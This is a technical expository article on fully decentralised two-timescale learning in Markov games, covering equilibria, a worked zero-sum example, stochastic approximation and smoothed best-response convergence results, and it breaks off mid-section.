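# Fully decentralised two-timescale learning in Markov games

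## Markov games and players who see only their own rewards

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several players who act repeatedly in a shared environment whose state changes with their joint actions. It is the standard model in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how such players can learn good behaviour from experience. Fully decentralised two-timescale learning is a family of algorithms for these games. Each player sees the current state, its own action and its own reward, and need not know that other players exist. Each player runs two updates at the same time, one much slower than the other, so that the slowly changing values stay almost fixed while the fast ones adjust.

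*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions groups of robots and urban traffic control as settings where players have to learn without a coordinator. Its algorithm slowly updates its estimates of how good each state is, and it converges in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reverses the speeds, so that the players' policies change slowly, and proves convergence in potential games, where a single function describes every player's incentives.

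### The game and its equilibria

A finite Markov game has finitely many players and states, and each player has finitely many actions. At every stage, all players observe the state $s$ and simultaneously choose their actions. The resulting joint action is $a$, where $a^i$ is player $i$'s action and $a^{-i}$ is the other players' actions. Player $i$ receives the reward $r^i(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. A Markov game with only one state is a repeated game, in which the players face the same payoff table at every stage, and one with only one player is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual setting of reinforcement learning.

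A reward $k$ stages ahead has weight $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953. In Shapley's version, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, the game has a positive probability of ending at every stage, so $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that play continues for another stage.

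A stationary policy $\pi^i$ gives the probability of each of player $i$'s actions in each state, regardless of the history or the time step. If the other players use stationary policies, player $i$ gains nothing by conditioning on the history, because player $i$ then faces an ordinary MDP, and a discounted MDP always has a stationary optimal policy.

Three functions measure how well a player does when everyone follows the policies $\pi$. The value function is the expected discounted reward from each state:

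$$v^i_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r^i(s_k,a_k) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big).$$

The global Q-function fixes the first joint action and lets the policies take over from the next stage:

$$Q^i_\pi(s,a) = r^i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v^i_\pi(s').$$

The local Q-function averages this over what the other players do, which leaves one number for each of player $i$'s own actions:

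$$q^i_\pi(s,a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\; Q^i_\pi(s,a^i,a^{-i}).$$

A player who cannot see the others' actions cannot fill in a table indexed by joint actions. It can still record what tends to follow each of its own actions, and this record approximates the local Q-function.

A best response to the other players' policies is a policy that gives player $i$ the highest possible value from every state. Policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by deviating alone. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, nobody gains more than $\varepsilon$. The Nash gap is the largest gain any player could get by deviating alone. Work on zero-sum games often uses the duality gap instead, which is the sum of the two players' largest gains. Maheshwari and colleagues use an equivalent one-stage test for equilibrium, which holds exactly when, in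 every state, each player gives positive probability only to actions that maximise its local Q-function. A player who knew its true local Q-function could therefore check its own part of this condition without further information about the others.

Shapley proved that every two-player zero-sum Markov game with discounting has a stationary equilibrium. In *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021) credit Fink (1964) and Takahashi (1964) with extending this result to any finite number of players and any rewards. Showing that an equilibrium exists is much weaker than showing that players can learn it, and the positive results on fully decentralised learning mostly concern games with additional structure.

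- In a **zero-sum game** two players have exactly opposed rewards, $r^1(s,a) + r^2(s,a) = 0$ everywhere.
- In a **common-interest game**, also known as a team or identical-interest game, all players receive the same reward.
- In a **Markov potential game** there is a function $\Phi$ of the state and the policies such that, whenever one player $i$ switches from $\pi^i$ to $\tilde\pi^i$ and the others stay put, $\Phi(s,\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) - \Phi(s,\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) = v^i_{\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}}(s) - v^i_{\pi}(s)$ from every state $s$.

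The potential condition must hold for whole policies and their discounted values, which is more demanding than requiring it for single-stage rewards. Every common-interest game satisfies it, with the shared value function as $\Phi$. Policies that maximise $\Phi$ from every state are a Nash equilibrium, but the players do not know $\Phi$. Even when someone does, as in a common-interest game, $\Phi$ is not concave in the policies and its maximum is hard to compute. Games outside these classes are called general-sum.

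### A zero-sum game with two states

In a small example, two players, Row and Column, each have two actions, the states are A and B, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The table gives Row's reward, which is Column's loss, and the probability that the next state is B.

| State and Row's action | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, Row plays 1 | +1, then B with probability 3/4 | −1, then B with probability 1/4 |
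| A, Row plays 2 | −1, then B with probability 1/4 | +1, then B with probability 3/4 |
| B, Row plays 1 | +3, then B with probability 1/2 | −1, then B with probability 1/2 |
| B, Row plays 2 | −1, then B with probability 1/2 | +1, then B with probability 1/2 |

In state A, Row wants the actions to match and Column wants them to differ. A match also makes state B more likely, and B is better for Row.

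Shapley's method reduces such a game to a series of one-stage games. Suppose Row expects to collect $v_A$ from state A onwards and $v_B$ from state B onwards. Adding the discounted expected value of the next state to the immediate reward turns each state into an ordinary payoff table, called the stage game. A zero-sum payoff table has a single equilibrium value, which is the most that Row can guarantee on average whatever Column does. The correct $v_A$ and $v_B$ are those for which the stage game at A has value $v_A$ and the stage game at B has value $v_B$.

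At A, a match is worth $m$ to Row and a mismatch is worth $n$, where

$$m = 1 + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac14 v_A + \tfrac34 v_B\big), \qquad n = -1 + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac34 v_A + \tfrac14 v_B\big).$$

The table has $m$ on its diagonal and $n$ off it. By symmetry, both players mix evenly, so the value is the average of $m$ and $n$, which is $(v_A+v_B)/4$. Setting this equal to $v_A$ gives $v_B = 3v_A$.

At B the next state does not depend on the actions, so future rewards add the same amount, $(v_A+v_B)/4$, to every cell and do not change the incentives. Let Row play action 1 with probability $x$. Column is indifferent when $3x-(1-x) = -x+(1-x)$, so $x = 1/3$. The table is symmetric, so Column also plays action 1 with probability 1/3, and Row's expected immediate reward is $3\cdot\tfrac13-\tfrac23 = \tfrac13$. Therefore $v_B = \tfrac13 + (v_A+v_B)/4$. Since $v_B = 3v_A$, the last term equals $v_A$,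 so $v_B = \tfrac13+v_A$, which gives $v_A = 1/6$ and $v_B = 1/2$. In equilibrium both players use the policy (1/2, 1/2) at A and (1/3, 2/3) at B.

Anyone who knows the whole game can find these values by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing it with the values of the resulting stage games. Ozdaglar and colleagues explain that this works because changing each entry of a payoff table by at most some amount changes the table's value by at most that amount, and discounting then multiplies the change by $\gamma$. In the example, the largest error therefore at least halves in each round.

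| Round | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 11/24 | 1/24 |
| 4 | 7/48 | 23/48 | 1/48 |

This procedure has no counterpart in general-sum games. Their payoff tables can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so there may be no single number to carry into the next round.

The stage game at A depends on the value estimates for A and B. With both estimates at zero, a match is worth 1 and a mismatch −1. With the correct values, they are worth 29/24 and −7/8. The difference between the match and mismatch payoffs is $m-n = 2+(v_B-v_A)/4$, which bad enough estimates can make negative. No reward in the example exceeds 3 in size, so no value exceeds $3/(1-0.5)=6$ in size. Estimates of 6 for A and −6 for B are within this limit, but they give Row −1/2 for a match and +1/2 for a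 mismatch, so Row would try to avoid matches when it should seek them. The equilibrium policy is still (1/2, 1/2) because this example is symmetric, but in most games wrong estimates would change the policy too.

### From full knowledge to none of the opponent

Shapley's procedure requires knowledge of every reward and transition probability. Minimax-Q, a learning algorithm that Michael Littman proposed in 1994, does not need this model, because the player estimates a global Q-function from the joint actions it observes. However, the player must be able to observe the opponent's actions, and the game must be zero-sum, because each update uses the equilibrium value of a zero-sum stage game.

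Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, isolated the second of these demands. They call a learning process uncoupled if a player's strategy adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions, though they may depend on the player's own payoff function and the others' strategies. Minimax-Q fails this condition because it treats the opponent's reward as the negative of the player's own. The classical rule of fictitious play meets it, since each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions without using the opponent's payoffs.

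An uncoupled learning rule can use the opponent's observed actions, but a fully decentralised rule uses only the states and the player's own actions and rewards.

| Setting | Own rewards and transition probabilities | Others' actions | Others' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley's procedure | known | no play needed | known |
| Minimax-Q | unknown | seen | known to be opposed |
| Uncoupled, with a model (fictitious play) | known | seen | unknown |
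| Uncoupled, without a model | unknown | seen | unknown |
| Fully decentralised | unknown | unseen | unknown |

*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) studies the opposite case, in which the learner sees the opponent's actions but never a payoff. In symmetric zero-sum games, the learner can still do about as well as the opponent by locally copying the opponent's actions.

The standard description of the bottom row comes from economics. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) is subtitled "learning to play Nash equilibrium without knowing you have an opponent", and it calls rules that ignore both the opponent's actions and the opponent's payoffs "radically uncoupled". Foster and Young introduce their rule, a form of random search for repeated games, with a man who lives alone, draws his actions from a hat and occasionally answers the telephone. He can follow the rule without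 a second person, but two such men whose payoffs depend on each other will end up near a Nash equilibrium most of the time. Germano and Lugosi later gave a variant in which players need not know that other people's actions determine their payoffs. Other terms have since appeared. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) uses "completely uncoupled" for rules that use only a player's own actions and payoffs, and *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) describes its learners as "completely oblivious to the presence of other decision makers".

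A fully decentralised player in a Markov game can still see the state, which Foster and Young's man lacks. In Maheshwari and colleagues' setting, players know the set of states, their own actions, the current state and the reward they have just received. They do not know the transition probabilities, anyone's reward function (including their own), the potential function or the settings of the others' learning rules, and they never learn what reward an action they did not take would have given. Players also have the discount factor, because it is part of their own objective. Sayin and colleagues add a bound $R$ on the size of any reward, so the player knows that its values lie between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$ and can start its estimates in that range. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) rules out shared random numbers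 and any other correlating device during learning.

A player who knows its own reward function can sometimes use its rewards to infer the other player's actions. In the two-state game, a Row player with the payoff table could infer Column's action at A from its own action and reward, since +1 means that the actions matched. Without the table, Row can observe that +1 sometimes follows action 1, but can't tell from this what Column played.

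*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) covers players who do not know about their opponents and players who choose to ignore them. Its main example is a new market in which the price moves gradually in response to the total output of all firms, but each firm observes only past prices and its own past output. Each firm fits a price equation that treats it as the only producer and attributes the remaining variation to noise. The equation is wrong, but its fitted coefficients absorb the rivals' combined effect, and Chu, Gao and Zhang prove that under a stability condition the firms still approach the equilibrium they would have played with full information. These games have continuous states and actions. For finite games, they note, such guarantees are largely limited to zero-sum and potential games.

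### Why ordinary Q-learning loses its guarantee

The obvious thing for a player in this position to do is to run a single-agent algorithm. Q-learning is the classic choice. After taking action $a^i$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the player updates one entry of its table:

$$\hat q(s,a^i) \leftarrow \hat q(s,a^i) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{b}\hat q(s',b) - \hat q(s,a^i)\Big).$$

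The step size $\alpha$ is the fraction by which the old estimate moves towards the new observation. Ozdaglar and colleagues restate a theorem that John Tsitsiklis proved in 1994. In an MDP, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the correct action values if the player tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as needed to reach the correct value, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of noise shrink to zero.

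The theorem applies to a player in a Markov game as long as the other players' policies stand still. Averaging rewards and transition probabilities over those policies gives a one-player problem, which Yorulmaz and colleagues call the player's induced MDP:

$$\bar r^i(s,a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid s)\, r^i(s,a), \qquad \bar p^i(s'\mid s,a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid s)\, p(s'\mid s,a).$$

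Q-learning solves this MDP and finds a best response, even if the player doesn't know that the averages depend on another player's actions. A learning rule is called rational if it converges to a best response whenever the other player's policy converges.

If the other players are also learning, $\pi^{-i}$ changes, and so do $\bar r^i$ and $\bar p^i$. Player $i$'s environment is then non-stationary. The proof of the theorem doesn't carry over to this case, because it relies on the estimates getting steadily closer to one fixed table of correct values. Here the correct table changes at every stage, and old observations come from earlier MDPs.

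This difficulty has been known since the 1990s. Sayin and colleagues cite Tan (1993) and Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) among the early examples of independent learners failing to converge, though the second paper's results are more encouraging than that suggests. Claus and Boutilier warned that the guarantee for Q-values no longer holds when several agents learn at once. They then compared independent learners with "joint action learners", who see everyone's actions, in repeated common-interest games. In the simplest game, two players get 10 if they choose the same option and 0 if they do not. If both explore uniformly at random, each faces a stationary environment, and the estimated value of each action settles at 5. When the players gradually explored less and chose the action with the higher estimate more often,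 independent learners soon coordinated, on either option about equally often over 100 trials. Seeing the other player's actions helped only a little. In other common-interest games, the players could settle on an inferior equilibrium. Q-learning has no general guarantee in this setting, but it may do well in particular games.

Learning is harder when the players' interests are opposed, as the two-state game shows. At equilibrium, both of Row's actions at A have local value 1/6. If Column drifts at A from playing action 1 half the time to playing it four times in five, Row's local values change to 19/24 for action 1 and −11/24 for action 2, although neither the rules nor Row's policy has changed. If Row responds by always playing action 1 at A, its value from A rises from 1/6 to about 1.04. Before that response, the pair of policies had a Nash gap of about 0.87, the gain available to Row at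 A. Column loses when the actions match, so it now does best to switch to action 2, which makes action 1 the worse choice for Row.

The change also affects state B. Once Row has responded, both of its local action values there rise from 0.50 to about 0.79, even though nobody behaves differently at B, because B sometimes leads to A and A has become more profitable. A local Q-function therefore changes with both the opponent's current mix of actions and the values of the possible next states. In a repeated game played for its immediate payoffs, only the opponent's mix changes. Convergence theorems for fictitious play in repeated games do not simply carry over to Markov games, because changes in the next-state values shift the stage game while the players are learning to play it.

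## Learning from one's own payoffs at two speeds in a single repeated game

In a repeated game, the local Q-function reduces to a list of action values $r^i(a^i,\pi^{-i})$, the expected reward of each action when the other players use the policies $\pi^{-i}$. A player can estimate these values from its own rewards, but they change as the other players learn. Researchers usually compare the learning rule with a differential equation to prove that players who learn this way reach an equilibrium.

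### Noisy updates and differential equations

Stochastic approximation, which goes back to work by Robbins and Monro in 1951, is the theory of updates of the form

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \alpha_n\big(F(\theta_n) + M_{n+1}\big).$$

Here $F(\theta)$ is the average direction of change at $\theta$, and $M_{n+1}$ is noise whose mean is zero given the past. In the simple case of estimating the mean reward $m$ of a single action, $F(\theta) = m - \theta$.

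Without the noise, this is Euler's method for solving the differential equation $d\theta/dt = F(\theta)$ numerically, and update $n$ advances the clock by $\alpha_n$. The usual conditions on the step sizes are the two from the Q-learning theorem:

$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition makes clock time grow without bound. If each noise term has variance at most $\sigma^2$, the total noise added after update $n$ has variance at most $\sigma^2\sum_{k\ge n}\alpha_k^2$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows because of the second condition. The estimates therefore follow the differential equation more and more closely over any fixed length of clock time.

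The basic theorem also requires the estimates to stay bounded and $F$ to be Lipschitz, meaning that the output of $F$ changes by at most a constant multiple of any change in its input. If the differential equation then has a single fixed point that attracts every solution, the estimates converge to that point with probability 1. We can therefore study whether a learning rule converges by analysing an equation without noise. But if the equation's solutions approach a cycle, the players may cycle too.

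### Two step sizes and Borkar's argument

The obvious way to deal with changing policies in a game is a nested loop, in which all players keep their policies fixed until they have good estimates of their action values, then adjust their policies a little and start again. This requires them to agree on when to keep their policies fixed and for how long. In the talk *Multiple-timescales learning in games*, Leslie (2025) recommends two timescales to avoid both decisions.

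Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed two coupled updates, a fast one for $x$ and a slow one for $y$:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n\big(f(x_n,y_n) + M_{n+1}\big), \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + \beta_n\big(g(x_n,y_n) + N_{n+1}\big).$$

Both step sizes satisfy the two usual conditions, and in addition $\beta_n/\alpha_n \to 0$. The argument has two stages.

1. Measure time by the fast clock, which advances by $\alpha_n$ per update. The slow variable then moves at speed $(\beta_n/\alpha_n)\,g$, which tends to zero, so $x$ follows $dx/dt = f(x,y)$ with $y$ held constant. Suppose that for every $y$ this equation has a single fixed point $\lambda(y)$ that attracts all solutions, and that $\lambda$ is Lipschitz. Then the distance between $x_n$ and $\lambda(y_n)$ tends to zero.
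2. Measure time by the slow clock, which advances by $\beta_n$. Since $x$ now stays close to $\lambda(y)$, the slow variable follows $dy/dt = g(\lambda(y),y)$. If this equation has a single fixed point $y^*$ that attracts all solutions, the pair converges to $(\lambda(y^*),y^*)$ with probability 1.

Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, describes the slow variable as "quasi-static" on the fast scale and the fast variable as "quasi-equilibrated" on the slow one. The fast update acts as an inner loop, but the slow update doesn't have to wait for it to finish.

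Steps of the form $n^{-\rho}$ satisfy the two usual conditions if $\rho$ is above 0.5 and at most 1. The table uses 0.6 for the fast update and 0.9 for the slow one.

| | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast step, $n^{-0.6}$ | 0.063 | 0.00025 |
| Slow step, $n^{-0.9}$ | 0.016 | 0.0000040 |
| Slow step divided by fast step | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| Time elapsed on the fast clock | 14 | 626 |
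| Time elapsed on the slow clock | 6.4 | 30 |

The ratio is $n^{-0.3}$, which shrinks slowly. It reaches 0.01 only after about 4.6 million updates, and 0.001 after ten billion.

To illustrate the ratio, suppose $x$ moves towards $y$ while $y$ moves towards a constant $c$, so that $f = y - x$ and $g = c - y$. Apart from noise, $x$ eventually trails $y$ by about $\beta_n/(\alpha_n-\beta_n)$ times the distance $y$ has left to travel. With the steps in the table, that is about a third of the distance at $n=100$ and 1.6% at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. A slow step of $n^{-1}$ would lower the ratio to 0.004 after a million updates, but the slow clock would then have reached only 14. The theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but gives no rate, which Leslie calls "the elephant in the two-timescales room".

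The theorem also requires the fast equation to have a single attracting fixed point. Borkar shows that without one, the slow variable may have more than one possible direction at each point, and the theorem no longer determines a single limit. This matters in games because several players who learn quickly may have more than one equilibrium to settle on.

### Turning action values into a policy

A player also needs a rule for choosing actions from its estimates. Always taking the action with the highest estimate works badly when the equilibrium is mixed. In the repeated game with the immediate rewards of state B from the two-state example, both players use the policy (1/3, 2/3) at equilibrium, and each of Row's actions is worth 1/3. Row therefore has no reason to prefer this mix to any other, and a tiny error in either estimate would make it play one action all the time.

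Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, use a smoothed best response instead. Given a list $q$ of action values, the player chooses the policy

$$\mathrm{br}_\tau(q) = \arg\max_{\mu}\big\{\mu\cdot q + \tau H(\mu)\big\},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all probability distributions on the player's actions and $\tau>0$ is the temperature. The function $H$ is smooth and strictly concave, and its slope becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero. This makes the maximiser unique and gives every action a positive probability. If $H$ is the entropy $-\sum_a \mu(a)\ln\mu(a)$, the result is the softmax formula

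$$\mathrm{br}_\tau(q)(a) = \frac{e^{q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q(b)/\tau}}.$$

If two actions differ in value by 1, the policy chooses the worse one with probability 0.27 at temperature 1 and 0.000045 at temperature 0.1. The policy approaches an exact best response as the temperature falls to zero, and uniform random choice as it rises.

Policies that are smoothed best responses to one another form a Nash distribution, also known as a quantal response equilibrium, which generally differs from a Nash equilibrium. The Nash distributions for the payoffs of state B with softmax are as follows.

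| Temperature | Row plays 1 | Column plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 |
| 0.01 | 0.334 | 0.332 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At temperature 0.1, Row's second action is worth 0.064 more than its first, and softmax turns this small difference into probabilities of 0.346 for the first action and 0.654 for the second. At the exact equilibrium the two actions have equal value, so softmax would give each probability 1/2. A player whose policy is a softmax of accurate values therefore cannot stay at that equilibrium.

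A lower temperature brings the Nash distribution closer to an equilibrium, but the player may hardly ever try some actions. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a softmax player with $m$ actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and temperature $\tau$ chooses each action with probability at least $1/((m-1)e^{2/\tau}+1)$. For two actions at temperature 0.1, this bound allows a player to try one of them only once in nearly 500 million plays.

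### Why smoothed best responses converge in some games

Suppose for the moment that every player knows its true action values and keeps moving its policy towards the smoothed best response. The limiting equation is the smoothed best-response dynamics,

$$\frac{d\pi^i}{dt} = b^i - \pi^i, \qquad b^i = \mathrm{br}_\tau\big(r^i(\cdot,\pi^{-i})\big).$$

The same equation describes a smoothed form of fictitious play.

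In a two-player zero-sum game, a short calculation shows that every solution converges. Let $R_i$ be player $i$'s payoff table and define

$$V = \sum_{i=1,2}\big(b^i\cdot R_i\pi^{-i} + \tau H(b^i) - \tau H(\pi^i)\big).$$

If each player's objective is its reward plus $\tau$ times its entropy, $V$ is the total that the two players could gain by switching separately to smoothed best responses. Chen and colleagues call it the entropy-regularised Nash gap. It is never negative, and it is zero only at the Nash distribution. Differentiating $V$ and using the concavity of $H$ gives

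$$\frac{dV}{dt} \;\le\; -V + \sum_{i=1,2} b^i\cdot R_i b^{-i}.$$

The last sum is the two players' combined reward when both use smoothed best responses. This is zero in a zero-sum game, so $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. For a common-interest game, the argument instead uses the shared expected reward plus $\tau$ times the players' total entropy. This quantity rises along every solution until the policies form a Nash distribution.

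The dynamics do not converge in every game. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a variant of rock-paper-scissors with actions 1, 2 and 3 arranged in a circle. A player scores a point if the opponent's action is the next one round the circle from its own, and neither player scores if the actions match. The game has a single Nash distribution, but with softmax at low temperatures the dynamics settle into a cycle around it. They also fail to converge at some temperatures in Jordan's three-player matching pennies game.

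### Estimating values from one's own rewards

After playing $a^i_n$ and receiving $R^i_n$, a player can update the estimate for that action and leave the others alone:

$$\hat q(a^i_n) \leftarrow \hat q(a^i_n) + \alpha_n\big(R^i_n - \hat q(a^i_n)\big).$$

The player makes this update for action $a$ only when it plays $a$, which happens with probability $\pi^i(a)$. The expected change per play is therefore

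$$\alpha_n\,\pi^i(a)\,\big(r^i(a,\pi^{-i}) - \hat q(a)\big),$$

so the estimate for an action with probability 0.5 moves ten times as fast as the estimate for one with probability 0.05. Dividing the step by the probability of the chosen action removes the difference. The update for $a$ becomes $1/\pi^i(a)$ times as large but still happens with probability $\pi^i(a)$, and the expected change is

$$\pi^i(a)\cdot\frac{\alpha_n}{\pi^i(a)}\big(r^i(a,\pi^{-i}) - \hat q(a)\big) = \alpha_n\big(r^i(a,\pi^{-i}) - \hat q(a)\big).$$

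The player can always do this, since it knows its own policy.

*Reinforcement learning in games* (Leslie, 2004) credits the idea to Fudenberg and Levine and gives two reasons for it. A player seldom tries an unlikely action, so each observation of it should count for more. The division also links the estimates to beliefs about the opponent. Suppose a player's estimates equal its action values against some opponent policy $\sigma$, while the opponent is using $\pi^{-i}$. If all the estimates move the same fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the true values, they become the action values against $(1-\alpha)\sigma + \alpha\pi^{-i}$. On average, the player behaves as if it had observed the opponent and updated a belief, although it may not know that there is an opponent. If the estimates move at different rates, they may not match the action values against any opponent policy.

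Dividing by $\pi^i(a)$ makes the estimates for rare actions noisier. If $\sigma_R^2$ is the mean squared difference between the reward and the current estimate, one update contributes a variance of roughly $\alpha^2\sigma_R^2/\pi^i(a)$, compared with $\alpha^2\sigma_R^2\,\pi^i(a)$ without the division. For an action played with probability 0.01, the division makes the variance 10,000 times as large.

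The long-run effect is easiest to see with fixed policies and a constant step. If each trial moves the estimate a fraction $s$ of the way towards a reward with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate's variance $w$ settles where $w = (1-s)^2w + s^2\sigma^2$, which gives $w = s\sigma^2/(2-s)$. The next table uses $\alpha = 0.01$, so $s$ is $0.01/\pi^i(a)$ with division by $\pi^i(a)$ and 0.01 without it. The delay is the number of plays it takes for the expected error to fall to about 37% of its original size.

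| Probability of the action | Delay, undivided | Delay, divided | Variance, undivided | Variance, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 plays | 100 plays | $0.005\,\sigma^2$ | $0.010\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.05 | 2,000 plays | 100 plays | $0.005\,\sigma^2$ | $0.11\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.01 | 10,000 plays | 100 plays | $0.005\,\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |

In the last row the divided step equals 1, so every trial replaces the estimate with the latest reward. For an action of probability 0.005 the divided step would be 2, and the variance would grow without limit. Sayin and colleagues prevent this by capping each player's divided step at 1. While the cap applies, the expected rates are unequal again. At a fixed temperature, however, the shrinking steps eventually fall below every action's probability, and the cap no longer applies.

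### From values alone to slow policies

*Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005), also by Leslie and Collins, studies players who use only these divided updates and always play the smoothed best response to their current estimates. There is no separate policy to update and only one speed. The estimates follow

$$\frac{d\hat q^i}{dt} = r^i\big(\cdot,\mathrm{br}_\tau(\hat q^{-i})\big) - \hat q^i.$$

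If the initial estimates are action values against some opponent policies, the policies implied by the estimates follow the smoothed best-response dynamics. In the thesis, Leslie proves that the starting point does not matter in two-player zero-sum games if the estimates stay bounded, because the part of the estimates that no opponent policy could produce decays like $e^{-t}$. In Leslie's simulation of Shapley's game at temperature 0.1, the players' policies kept cycling, as the differential equation predicts.

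Leslie and Collins's 2003 paper instead gives each player a separate policy that changes more slowly than the value estimates:

$$\pi^i_{n+1} = \pi^i_n + \beta_n\big(\mathrm{br}_\tau(\hat q^i_n) - \pi^i_n\big), \qquad \frac{\beta_n}{\alpha_n}\to 0.$$

In reinforcement learning, this is called an actor-critic design, in which the critic estimates values and the actor is the policy. Borkar's argument applies directly. With all policies held fixed, the estimate for action $a$ follows $d\hat q^i(a)/dt = \pi^i(a)\,(r^i(a,\pi^{-i}) - \hat q^i(a))$, so it converges to the true value as long as the player keeps trying the action. The slow policies then follow the smoothed best-response dynamics as if every player knew its action values. The estimate updates don't need to be divided by the action probabilities here, because even the slower estimates have time to converge before the policies change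 much.

At a fixed temperature, both designs end at a Nash distribution. Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, lower the temperature during play so that the players reach a Nash equilibrium. They show that the policies move towards $\varepsilon_n$-best responses (actions or mixes of actions whose reward is within $\varepsilon_n$ of the best possible), with $\varepsilon_n\to 0$. This process has the same limiting equation as fictitious play, although the players have far less information.

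The temperature must not fall too quickly, or the players would stop trying some actions and their estimates would go out of date. Leslie and Collins set it to

$$\tau_n = \frac{\max_a \hat q(a) - \min_a \hat q(a)}{\rho\ln n},$$

which guarantees that the smoothed best response gives each of $m$ actions a probability of at least $1/(m\,n^{\rho})$. If the value steps shrink like $n^{-\rho_v}$ and the policy steps like $n^{-\rho_p}$, the proof requires $\rho < \rho_p - \rho_v$. A player may wait about $n^\rho$ plays before trying a rare action again, and in that time the other policies can move by about $n^{\rho-\rho_p}$. This movement has to be small compared with the value step.

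Leslie and Collins tested the method with $\rho_p=1$, $\rho_v=0.6$ and $\rho=0.1$ in a two-action game whose equilibrium policies are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Over ten million plays, the policies spiralled in towards the equilibrium. But these settings are very cautious. The guaranteed minimum probability of each action is still about 0.10 by then, so in a game where a player should always choose the same action, the policy would remain some way from equilibrium.

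### Different speeds for different players

The 2003 paper also uses unequal speeds to deal with games in which the ordinary dynamics cycle. Every player still learns its action values on the fastest timescale, but the players now adjust their policies at different speeds. If player 2 is faster than player 1 in a two-player game, its policy stays close to its smoothed best response to player 1, and player 1's policy follows

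$$\frac{d\pi^1}{dt} = \mathrm{br}^1_\tau\big(\mathrm{br}^2_\tau(\pi^1)\big) - \pi^1,$$

where $\mathrm{br}^i_\tau(\pi)$ is player $i$'s smoothed best response to the policy $\pi$. A policy over three actions has only two free numbers, so in Shapley's game this equation describes motion in a plane. Leslie and Collins calculate that the flow always contracts area. A closed cycle would have to enclose a constant area, so there can be no cycle, and the policies converge.

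A similar argument applies to a version of matching pennies with any number of players. Each player wants to match the next one, except the last, who wants to differ from the first. If the first player is the slowest and favours heads, the last player responds by favouring tails. The players in between then favour tails too, which pushes the first player back towards an even mix.

With three or more players, the method needs the extra assumption that the faster players settle on a single response whenever the slower players' policies are fixed. This can fail in a common-interest game, where the faster players may have several ways to coordinate. With two players the assumption holds automatically, but there is still no general convergence theorem. In the 2025 talk, Leslie reported having "yet to find a game" in which the two-player equation does not converge.

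Leslie and Collins suggest that players could avoid having to agree on speeds by drawing their step-size exponents at random, since two independent draws from a continuous distribution almost never coincide. This satisfies the theorem, but the speeds may separate too slowly to help in practice. With exponents 0.70 and 0.75, the slower player's step is still half the faster player's after a million plays.

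The table sets out the convergence results for each method.

| Method | What changes slowly | Limit | Games covered by a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies, fixed temperature (2003) | All players' policies | Nash distribution | Two-player zero-sum; common-interest with any number of players |
| Different speeds for different players (2003) | Policies, at a different speed for each player | Nash distribution | Two-player zero-sum; two-player common-interest; Shapley's game; matching pennies with any number of players |
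| Individual Q-learning (2005) | Nothing | Nash distribution | Two-player zero-sum; two-player common-interest |
| Separate policies, falling temperature (2006) | Policies and temperature | Nash equilibrium | Two-player zero-sum; potential games; almost all games in which one of two players has only two actions |

### What breaks when play also changes the state

In a Markov game, the payoff tables $R_i$ of the stage games change as the players' value estimates change. The calculation for zero-sum games then gains another term:

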